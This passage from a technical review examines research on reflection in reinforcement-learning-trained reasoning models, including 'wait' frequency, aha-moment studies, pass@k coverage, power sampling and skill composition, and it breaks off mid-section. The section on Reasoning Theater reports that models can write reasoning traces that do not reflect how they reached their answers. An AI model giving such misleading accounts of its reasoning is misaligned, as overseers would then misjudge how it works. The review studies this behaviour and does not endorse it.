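Kou and colleagues looked for substitute phrases in their own runs on Qwen2.5-Math. "Hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" rarely appeared at the start of a sentence, while "however" was common. This rules out a simple change of vocabulary, but not silent checking. The researchers acknowledge that they measured the form of the language rather than the underlying behaviour.

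The behaviour is hard to measure. Ten annotators labelled 60 sentences from OLMo-3 according to whether each revised an earlier statement. When their labels were weighted to represent all of the model's sentences, the share that revised an earlier statement rose from 1.3% in the base model to 15.9% late in reinforcement learning. A language model's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it marked revisions in the base model's text where the annotators marked none. A second model's labels roughly matched the annotators'. Many claims about reflection, on both sides of the dispute, rely on judge models that nobody has checked against human labels.

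If the human labels are right, revising became about twelve times as common, while "wait" became only about three times as common. The sample is tiny, and the uncertainty range around the 15.9% is 4.4% to 36.0%, so the twelvefold estimate is very imprecise. But even the low end of that range suggests a real increase, and a study that counted only "wait" would have understated it.

Another reply is to accept the evidence that the behaviour was inherited but argue that making a rare habit reliable matters in itself. When a base model reflects in only 0.6% of its answers, nobody can rely on it to catch a mistake in a long calculation.

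The evidence doesn't fully support this reply either, because nobody has shown that the 0.6% and the later habit are the same behaviour at different strengths. A reflective phrase in a base model's output may be forum language that happens to fit, and training may link the phrase to a procedure for checking. OLMo-3's higher d′ is consistent with such a change.

### What the data leaves unexplained

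Most of the models that Kou and colleagues studied inherited "wait" from their training data, but that doesn't explain why its frequency later changed. The same OLMo-3 base model wrote the word more often after one training recipe and less often after another, and the base model's training data was identical in both cases. The study also applied reinforcement learning only to models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. R1-Zero has 671 billion, and the model that Tang and colleagues say learned to verify its work unaided has a trillion. Tang and colleagues don't report how often their base model wrote phrases like "wait" before the training, which makes their result harder to interpret.

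It also matters which training data is meant. By the end of its main pretraining, OLMo-3 had been trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text, including many examples of people changing their minds, yet it almost never wrote "wait" while doing mathematics. The rate jumped only when its developers added reasoning traces, which presumably came from earlier reasoning models. Models that learned the word by imitating R1 certainly got it from an earlier reasoning model. The inheritance view is right that training data was the immediate source of the behaviour in these later models, but the relevant data came from other models that had been through reinforcement learning.

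R1-Zero is near the start of that chain, since its base model's training text predates o1. Whatever taught DeepSeek-V3-Base to write "Wait, I'm overthinking" is the best candidate for an inherited source. How much reinforcement learning added depends on how often the base model already wrote such phrases. The count by Liu and colleagues doesn't show this because "wait" wasn't on their list.

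## The case that visible changes of mind seldom help

The habit of writing "wait" may do models little good. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) make the most detailed case for this view in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. The two Princeton researchers collected more than a million traces from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and found that answers were usually less accurate when the model had changed its approach partway through. They conclude that such changes are a symptom of unstable reasoning and not a way for models to correct themselves.

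People often confuse three claims about reflection: that it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones, that it makes answers right, and that the model's words accurately describe how it reached its answer. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, reflection might rescue a few failing attempts and still be more common in wrong answers. Writing "this is wrong" might also help a model that hasn't detected an error, because the words become part of its input and can lead it to recalculate correctly.

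### An aha moment in three conditions

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call any change of approach within a trace a shift, and reserve "aha moment" for something stricter. Checkpoint k is an aha moment for problem q if it meets three conditions:

- Earlier failure: Pᵢ(correct | q) < δ₁ for every earlier checkpoint i. The model had kept getting the problem wrong.
- Earlier stability: Pᵢ(shift | q) < δ₂ for every earlier checkpoint i. Its traces on the problem had rarely changed approach.
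- Gain in accuracy: Pₖ(correct | q, shift) − Pₖ(correct | q) > δ₃. At checkpoint k, the traces with a shift are right more often than the model's traces on that problem as a whole.

The researchers estimated each probability P from eight sampled answers and usually set the thresholds δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ to 1/8. Suppose a model had always failed a problem without changing approach. At the next checkpoint, two of its eight traces contain a shift, and one of those two gives the only correct answer. Accuracy is 1/2 among traces with a shift and 1/8 overall, so the gain is 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8, well above the threshold. The definition combines both senses of "aha moment", the change within a trace and the change during training.

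The researchers gave the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 500 mathematics problems from MATH-500, 130 cryptic crossword clues, and 500 boards of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free one car. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B only the mathematics problems. All three models had already been trained to follow instructions, and the researchers trained them further with GRPO. Every 50 training steps, they sampled eight answers to each problem at each of four temperatures.

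To find shifts, the researchers searched the traces for phrases such as "hold on" and "scratch that", then asked GPT-4o whether the model had actually revised its plan after the phrase. They recorded no shift in doubtful cases.

### How answers with a shift turned out

Overall, 6.31% of the traces contained a shift.

| Model | Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
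|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

The paper's headline figures for the smallest model are 2.57% accuracy with a shift and 16.44% without one. That gap is misleadingly large because about five in six of this model's shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without a shift. Excluding Rush Hour, the figures are about 15% and 28%.

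In crosswords, by contrast, traces that contained a shift were more likely to end in a correct answer. A solver who has settled on the wrong kind of wordplay can't succeed without switching, and a wrong candidate is often easy to spot because it has the wrong number of letters. But only about 1,000 crossword traces contained a shift, and when the researchers compared answers to the same clue, the advantage fell to about 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

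Aha moments in the strict sense were rarer than shifts, at 1.79% of samples by the paper's count. The conditions partly guarantee this, because a model that improves by only a few points in training can't have learned to solve many problems that it had always failed before. The smallest model also changed approach so seldom on the mathematics problems that at most about a fifth of its groups of eight answers would contain a shift to compare with the other answers. The exact count is somewhat uncertain, because an appendix table gives negative average gains for some sets of aha moments, even though the definition requires a gain.

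### Whether the trouble came before the shift

Models may change approach mainly on hard problems, which they would get wrong anyway. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested this by comparing answers to the same problem. The gap on mathematics shrank from 18 points to 8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 38 to 8 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 18 to 5 for Llama. Differences between problems therefore explain more than half of the gap for each model, but not all of it.

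Some attempts at a problem also go worse than others, and this comparison can't correct for that. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times. In 90 attempts nothing seems wrong, and 60% of those are right. In the other 10, the model runs into a contradiction and changes approach, and 20% of those are right. Only 5% would have been right if it had carried on. Attempts with a shift are then much less accurate than the others, even though the shift quadrupled the model's chance of success.

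The researchers' prompts make this pattern more likely. For crosswords, they told the model to start again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if any of its checks failed. For mathematics, they told it to repeat its steps if it spotted an error. Under these instructions, a model changes approach after something has gone wrong.

In one trace that GPT-4o classified as a shift, the model had to count the possible values of a whole number a, given that a and a larger whole number b have a greatest common divisor of 210 and a least common multiple of 210³. It left 7 out of the prime factors of 210 and concluded that a and b were equal. It identified the contradiction with the question, tried a more general approach, and answered that there were infinitely many values. The correct answer is 8. Changing approach was sensible, but the model never found the errors that had caused the contradiction.

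Shifts didn't become more common or more helpful as training went on. Training with GRPO should not spread a habit that is less common in right answers than in wrong answers to the same problem. Reflective words did become more frequent during the training of R1-Zero and OLMo-3. This suggests that reconsidering accompanied success more often in those models, although other features of their training may have contributed.

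### Small models, short answers and an AI judge

The models in the Princeton study improved little with training. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 31% to 35%, Qwen2.5-7B from 62% to 66%, and Llama from 40% to 48%. The claims about useful reflection concern models that improved far more, so the study can show that changes of approach are often useless, but not that they were useless in R1-Zero.

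The researchers also limited each mathematics answer to 750 tokens. A model that abandons its first approach after 500 tokens has only 250 left for another, so the limit penalises even sound changes of approach. R1-Zero's correct answers to MATH problems probably averaged well over 1,000 tokens.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried to meet the objection about size by testing DeepSeek-R1 itself with similar prompts. On MATH-500, it got 54.3% of answers right without a shift and 20.4% with one. However, in DeepSeek's own tests even R1-Zero solved about 90% of the hardest MATH problems. Something in the Princeton set-up, perhaps the length limit or the strict matching of answers, was probably holding R1 back. The paper also gives two very different rates for shifts in R1's mathematics traces, at most 0.25% in the main text and about 5% in the appendix.

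The labels are another weak point. On a set of 20 traces, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators 90% of the time, but pairs of annotators agreed with each other only 70% of the time, a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Twenty traces is a small sample for checking a million labels, particularly since Kou and colleagues found that an AI judge could mark revisions where people saw none.

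The annotators' instructions also excluded minor repairs to arithmetic or algebra. If GPT-4o applied its own rules the same way, the study left out much of the self-correction that is most likely to work, such as fixing a slip. OLMo-3 became more likely to write "wait" after errors of this kind.

### Models that work with pictures

Two studies of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, reached similar conclusions. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) reports a search for phrases such as "re-check" in 16 answers to each question in MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B already used these phrases before reinforcement learning, and MM-Eureka, a version of the same model after reinforcement learning, used them about twice as often. Answers containing them were right 20.2% of the time before the training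 and 18.7% afterwards, while the model's overall score on MathVision rose from 24.9% to 28.4%.

Reinforcement learning therefore improved the model without making its reflective answers any more accurate. This may be because reflection does nothing, or because the trained model solves more of the easier problems without reflecting and reflects on harder ones than before. Liu and colleagues held difficulty constant by comparing answers to the same problem, and found that R1-Zero's reflective answers were no more accurate than its other answers on nearly half of the problems they examined.

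In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models can judge their own work. They sampled several answers to each question, then chose a final answer either by taking the most common one (voting) or by asking the model which was best. Voting usually gave better results, sometimes by a wide margin. On a set of geometry problems, a model called VLAA-Thinker-3B scored 44.2% with a single answer, 46.4% with voting among four, and 27.5% when it chose among four itself. Models in this family tended to redo the question instead of judging the answers. Some models chose better when the researchers withheld the picture.

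A model that can't recognise its own correct answers will have trouble knowing when to reconsider, but choosing among finished answers is a different task from catching an error midway through one. Wu and colleagues also studied aha moments directly, using an AI judge to identify answers that contained backtracking or verification. They report that these answers were no more accurate, but they don't give the accuracy of answers without these behaviours. For three of their five models, accuracy on answers with an aha moment is higher than the model's best overall score on the geometry problems with four samples. For the 7-billion-parameter VL-Rethinker, it is 65.5% compared with 61.9%. The comparison is rough because the best score was picked from several ways of sampling, but it hardly supports a finding of no benefit.

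### Telling a model to reconsider

To find out whether reconsidering improves answers, researchers have to make a model reconsider and measure the difference. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had their models answer each problem once, then ran them again with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose by 8.41 percentage points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The gain was 0.45 points on crosswords and almost zero on Rush Hour.

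The authors say that triggering reconsideration reliably improves accuracy, but their appendix reports that it made Llama worse. The paper gives the number of answers that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, so it is possible to work out how often each model repaired or spoiled its first answer on the mathematics problems:

| Model | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Change in accuracy |
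|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23% | 23% | +8.41 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 17% | +5.97 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22% | 37% | −4.19 points |

The smallest model repaired wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rate. Its score rose only because about two thirds of its first answers were wrong, so it repaired more answers than it spoiled. If two thirds had been right, the same rates would have lowered its score. The model may still have been somewhat able to detect wrong answers, since it could have changed many of them to other wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B repaired wrong answers at twice the rate it spoiled right ones.

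The gains were larger when the model had been uncertain the first time. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every token that could come next, and p is the probability the model gives to each. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 if it is split evenly between two. The researchers averaged entropy over the answer. In a follow-up with three different cues, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a correct second answer by 2.2 to 2.5, after allowing for whether the first answer was correct.

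The models' spontaneous shifts were not consistently linked to uncertainty. If the shifts were symptoms of instability, they should be more common when entropy, the measure of uncertainty, is high. This was the case for crosswords and Rush Hour, but on mathematics the smallest model changed approach less often when it was uncertain. Among its most uncertain mathematics answers, those with a shift were 7 points less accurate, but once the researchers accounted for which problem the model was solving, the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish the gap from zero.

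The experiment shows that an instruction to reconsider can improve some models' answers. It doesn't isolate the effect of the word "wait", because the cue also included an instruction to think step by step, which researchers have long used to improve answers. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, adding the word alone helped a Qwen model far less than pushing its hidden states towards reflection. The word seems to help only if the model can do something useful next.

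### Practice on the Countdown game

Gandhi and colleagues found a difference between Qwen and Llama that may help explain why the same cue helped one family and hurt the other. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

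Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results and backtracked much more often than Llama. To test whether this caused the difference, the researchers first gave Llama a small amount of training on worked Countdown problems, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples, which showed backtracking alone or together with checking, setting subgoals or working backwards from the target. After priming, Llama improved with reinforcement learning at least as much as Qwen had.

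The most surprising result was that Llama learned just as well from examples with only wrong solutions as from correct ones, as long as the wrong ones contained the right behaviours. It therefore can't have improved by copying correct solutions. Extra length didn't explain the improvement either. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%. Qwen also stopped exploring the useful behaviours after training on examples with empty reasoning.

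Gandhi and colleagues then repeated the test with more varied material. They selected mathematical web pages that contained the behaviours and others with very few of them, and had a model rewrite both sets in the same question-and-answer format. Llama caught up with Qwen after training on the first set but improved only a little after training on the second.

These experiments are the strongest evidence that reflective behaviour has an effect, because the researchers changed the behaviour and held the rest of the training nearly constant. During reinforcement learning, the model primed with all the behaviours strengthened its backtracking and checking, while its use of subgoals and working backwards faded. Backtracking and checking would probably have faded too if they never helped.

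But the experiments measured how much a model later learned, not whether a given change of mind improved an answer. A model that tries several approaches finds the right answer more often, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce. That could be true even if most changes of approach failed. Countdown also suits this behaviour unusually well, because a player can check any attempt exactly and usually has many others to try. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's models lacked this advantage on much of their mathematics, where a wrong answer can look as good as a right one.

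### Whether the words match the computation

A model computes each token from hidden states that never appear in the trace. Rewards for correct answers encourage it to write text that leads to them, but this text need not describe how the model reached them. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compare the trace with ordinary conversation, in which a cooperative speaker tries to be relevant, truthful, brief and clear. Training discourages irrelevant or false steps because they tend to produce wrong answers, but it does much less to discourage a model from going on at length after it has settled on an answer. The paper also reviews earlier studies, which found that models can give plausible explanations that leave out what determined the answer.

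Boppana and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, to find out when a model settles on an answer. Each probe used the model's hidden states up to a given point in the trace to predict which of four options the model would finally choose. The researchers compared these predictions with those of another language model that was given only the text up to that point. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, both much larger than the models in the Princeton study.

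On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall, the probes could often predict the final choice almost from the start, long before the reader could. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe had predicted its answer with over 90% confidence from the first step. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader both began near chance, and for R1 they improved at almost the same rate. R1 seems to have written out reasoning it didn't need for the history question, but to have worked out many of the science answers as it wrote.

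Changes of mind were more common in responses where the probe's confidence was lower. In 215 of R1's 522 responses to MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, so the model was apparently sure from the start. These responses contained about 20 changes of mind or sudden realisations per 1,000 steps, where a step is one paragraph of the trace. The other responses contained about 45. The paper's abstract overstates this difference of roughly two to one when it says such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of belief.

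In some cases the words and the hidden states did change together. When R1 was asked for the output of a short Python 3 program, it at first leaned towards an answer that was right only for Python 2. Around step 38, its text mentioned the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

Such agreement shows that a change of mind was real, but not that it helped. The probes predicted the answer the model would give, whether right or wrong, and a real change of mind can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

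Stopping a trace early is a crude way to remove later changes of mind. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident on MMLU-Redux, they kept 97% of its accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half of the tokens. Most of what R1 wrote after those points, including any second thoughts, made little difference to its score. But the traces were left intact up to those points, so the result doesn't show whether earlier changes of mind helped. Blocking only words like "wait" and letting the model carry on would test their effect more directly.

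The probes also gave mixed results on whether the words come before or after the change they seem to report. Boppana and colleagues looked for written changes of mind within ten steps of a jump in the probe's prediction. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to write a reconsideration after such a jump as at other times, as one would expect if the text reports an earlier change. The pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, written changes of mind tended to come before the jumps, so the words may have helped cause the change. Both patterns depended heavily on the window length and jump size the researchers chose.

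## Whether training extends what a model can solve

Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers much more accurate, whether or not reconsidering them helps. If training creates new abilities, the trained model should solve some problems that the base model can't solve at all. If training only strengthens abilities the base model learned from its data, the base model should already solve nearly all of the same problems occasionally. Researchers test this by giving the base and trained models hundreds of tries at each problem and comparing their pass@k.

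### Why the two scores can move in opposite directions

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of tries. After training, it solves the first on 95% of tries and never solves the second.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the first problem | 2% | 95% |
| Success rate on the second problem | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 2% | 47.5% |
| Average pass@256 | about 99% | about 50% |

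The trained model does far better when it gives a single answer, but worse when someone can check 256 answers and keep the right one. This can happen because the probabilities of all the answers a model might write must add up to 100%. If training makes the model use one generally successful approach almost every time, little probability is left for an unusual approach that some problems need.

### Where the curves cross

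The best-known evidence of this pattern comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO. Each model had up to 128 or 1,024 tries at each problem in six sets of mathematics problems. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On one set, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. Results were similar for programming problems and for mathematics problems with pictures.

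For the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers also reported which problems each version had solved at least once:

| Solved by | AIME 2024, 1,024 tries | MATH-500, 128 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 63.3% | 92.4% |
| Base model only | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Trained model only | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Neither | 23.3% | 3.0% |

The base model's lead on AIME 2024 comes from four of its 30 problems. On MATH-500, the base model solved 18 problems that the trained model missed, and the trained model solved five that the base model missed. Those five could be new abilities or just luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 200 tries on average will often fail to solve it in 128.

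In another experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six versions of reinforcement learning. With 256 tries per problem, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH-500 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On 821 harder problems from Omni-MATH, the base model scored 69.1% and the trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7%. The paper's statement that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones is therefore too strong. Training more than doubled pass@1 on the harder problems but hardly changed pass@256.

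Coverage fell more clearly when they kept training with GRPO:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones. The training set had 2,000 problems, so at 256 per step the model went through it more than 50 times. It was probably becoming specialised in those problems, which could have reduced the range of problems it could solve. The result shows that long training on a small set can narrow a model, but it is weaker evidence about long training on varied problems. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for more than 8,000 steps.

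Yue and colleagues couldn't test R1-Zero because no public API offered it and their own copy ran too slowly to produce hundreds of answers per problem. They instead used Magistral-Medium, a large model that the French company Mistral trained with reinforcement learning alone. With one try, it solved about seven more AIME 2024 problems than its starting model, and about eight more from 2025. The gap narrowed steadily with more tries. In their slides for the NeurIPS conference, Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current training in the open-source community. A later experiment by Tang and colleagues with a trillion-parameter model fits the pattern less well, because pass@1024 rose before levelling off.

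### How surprising the trained model's answers are

Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They measured this with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, p is the probability the model gives each token, and the sum runs over all the tokens. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own answers.

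Perplexity is an average, though, so it can be low even when the base model is very unlikely to make a few decisive choices. Suppose that a trained model's solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives ten of them a probability of only 1%. Those ten tokens raise the perplexity by less than 5% compared with what it would be if they were certain. But the base model would make all ten choices only once in 10²⁰ attempts. Low perplexity is therefore weak evidence that the base model would ever write the same solution, though it might still reach the same answer by another route.

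### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. With that many tries, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 77% of the problems and the trained model solved 63%. The comparison is loose because language models don't guess evenly across the range, but it shows that a single correct answer among many tries can be weak evidence that a model is able to solve a problem.

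Lucky guesses probably also help the base model more. A model that gives 300 different answers to a problem it can't solve is more likely to guess the right number than one that repeats the same three. Training tends to make answers less varied, so a base model could overtake a trained one when both get many attempts (high k), without reasoning better on any problem.

Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain the base models' results. Their programming problems required code that passed every test, which is nearly impossible by luck, and the base models still caught up with the trained ones. They also read reasoning traces by hand for AIME problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of tries, looking for at least one sound trace that led to the right answer. They found one for five of the base model's six problems, after excluding an unclear case, and for four of the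 trained model's six. On grade-school problems with similarly low success rates, they found a sound trace for 24 of 25 in the base model and 23 of 25 in the trained one.

These checks suggest that most of the successes were real, but one trace that the paper prints as correct isn't sound. The problem is to find how many of 900 residents own all four of the items listed. The base model first gets a negative number of people, writes that there must be an error, and tries again. Its second attempt ends in a false equation. In the third, it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it reaches the correct answer, 73.

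The model's final equation is right, so it wasn't simply guessing. It also detected twice that something was wrong, without any reinforcement learning. But it succeeded by luck, and the trace still passed a careful human check. On very hard problems, where pass@k may depend on one success in a thousand, a few such traces could noticeably change the result.

### Getting better answers without training

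If training only makes good answers more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaling the results to total 100%. An answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Developers already use a simpler method, low-temperature sampling, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. This can give different results from sharpening the choice between complete answers. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of starting with one opening, which always leads to the same solution, and a 60% chance of starting with another, which leads to two different solutions equally often. The first solution is the most probable, at 40% compared with 30% for each of the others. Sharpening complete answers raises the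 probability of the first opening to 61%, whereas sharpening only the opening lowers it to 16%. Karan and Du's method, power sampling, therefore takes account of where each choice leads.

A program can't list every possible answer, so the researchers used an approximation. The model writes 192 tokens. The software then picks a random point in the text and has the model rewrite everything after it. It compares the sharpened probabilities of the old and new versions to decide which to keep, without checking whether the answer is correct. It repeats this ten times before the model writes the next 192 tokens.

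The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were:

| Method | MATH-500 | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO training on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and did better on programming, though it used almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Simply sampling at a low temperature achieved about two thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH-500. Power sampling's largest advantage over GRPO in the paper, almost 60 points on programming, was with Phi-3.5-mini. But GRPO training had gone wrong there, lowering the model's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so beating it isn't much of an achievement.

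With many tries, power sampling also did better than GRPO, and its coverage eventually matched the base model's. *Power-SMC* (2026), which describes a faster version of the method, reports the same pattern.

Other researchers changed the reward instead of the sampling. Karan and Du cite experiments that rewarded models for confidence, and a study by Shao and colleagues that tried random rewards. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so if a model improves under it, the improvement must come from abilities the model already had or from a side effect of the update rule. A rising score would then be poor evidence that the model had learned a new way to solve problems.

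### A harder test of power sampling

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Their base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved 10.0% with one try, and GRPO raised this to 19.3%. Power sampling did no better than always choosing the most probable token. On the easier MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, but GRPO reached 84.4%.

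On the AIME problems, power sampling nearly doubled the share of responses that ended without an answer or got stuck in repetition. Repeated text is very predictable, so a method that favours probable text may produce more of it. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) adds that power sampling beats low temperature only when the base model is already fairly well suited to the task. Karan and Du's result may therefore hold mainly for problems the base model can already handle fairly well.

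Zhang and colleagues then looked for the decisions that make the trained model better. They let the base model write the answer but used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most probable next token. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

The first borrowed word was always "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. When the researchers made the base model begin with "Alright" and write everything else itself, accuracy rose to 13.2%. That increase was about a third of the gain. The word contains no mathematics, so it probably steered the model towards a kind of text it had learned earlier.

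The later choices contributed more. Replacing them with the base model's most probable tokens gave only 14.7%, so the trained model's particular choices mattered. Using fixed rules to insert words such as "Wait" didn't produce the same benefit. This result supports a compromise between the two views. The base model could carry out almost all of a good solution, but it didn't reliably make the few decisions that led to one, and reinforcement learning taught it to make them.

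The combined system also kept much of the base model's variety. With 256 tries, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. A mixture of complete answers from the two models, with the same accuracy on a single try, solved about as many as the trained model. Improving accuracy therefore doesn't have to reduce coverage, although running two models for every token takes a lot of compute.

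### Combining skills

Researchers can also look for new abilities by teaching a model two skills separately and testing whether reinforcement learning teaches it to combine them. They can control this training better than they can control a base model's exposure to contest mathematics.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. They classified solutions by structure. For example, (a + b) × (c + d) combines two sums that can be calculated separately, while a − (b ÷ (c + d)) is a chain that must be calculated in order, starting with c + d. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, using structures they hadn't seen in training. The models learned balanced structures before deep chains, and still had trouble with chains that branch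 to the right, like the second example. Pass@k would not show these patterns, because it measures only whether the model reached the target.

Larger models also improve at combined problems when they practise on them. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers joined pairs of problems so that the model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. They then tested models on chains of three. The figures are average accuracy over eight answers:

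| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The gains are large, but the models may have become more reliable at each part without learning anything new about combining the parts. If the three parts were equally hard and independent, a model that solved each part 74% of the time would complete the chain about 40% of the time. Raising the success rate on each part to 89% would be enough to explain the smallest model's gain.

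Two more recent studies suggest that models need some experience of combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares training on separate data-structure operations with training on tasks that combine them, and finds that practising the operations separately isn't enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers first trained models on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on algebra problems with three to five linked parts. Models improved substantially if their worked examples had included two-part problems, but didn't improve at all if they had seen only single parts, even though they had the separate skills. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this conflicts with an earlier experiment, which found that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they already had.

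The failure makes sense if the untrained model never completed a chain and so never earned a reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that this happens with problems just beyond a model's ability, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. A curriculum that starts with easier versions could provide the first successes. The two-part examples in *Select and Improve* may have done this. Reinforcement learning then extended the skill to longer chains, so the model did more than repeat solutions it had already learned, although it did not invent the skill from nothing.

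### What a rare success is worth

Whether this counts as extending a model's abilities depends partly on how rare a success can be and still count as an ability. With enough tries, even a program that picks tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof. Yue and colleagues accept this, but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 tries, which is affordable. That is a reasonable practical limit, but it depends on the price of computation, so a problem could move inside the base model's "boundary" because chips became cheaper.

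Showing that a model can't solve a problem is just as hard. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 0.3%, so training that seems to have removed an ability may only have made successes rarer. Pass@k is therefore more useful for showing that a base model can solve a problem than for ruling it out.

A rare correct answer is also of little use to someone who can't recognise it, such as a user who asks a medical question. For that user, training has in practice added an ability if it raises the model's success rate from one in a thousand to nine in ten.

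The distinction between reliability and ability also becomes less useful on longer tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model can't recover from a failed one. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will finish 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but no realistic number of attempts would have shown that it could do the whole task.

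## How a change in behaviour differs from a gain in benchmark score

Because errors compound over a long task, steady progress on each step can look like a sudden jump in the final score. The jump may suggest that a model works in a new way when it only makes fewer mistakes. A model can also start to behave differently in ways that no benchmark measures. Experiments have shown scores rising without a particular change in behaviour. In the study of "wait", most of the zero-RL models became much more accurate without adopting the word.

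### One improvement, several scores

Consider again a 20-step problem in which one wrong step spoils the answer.

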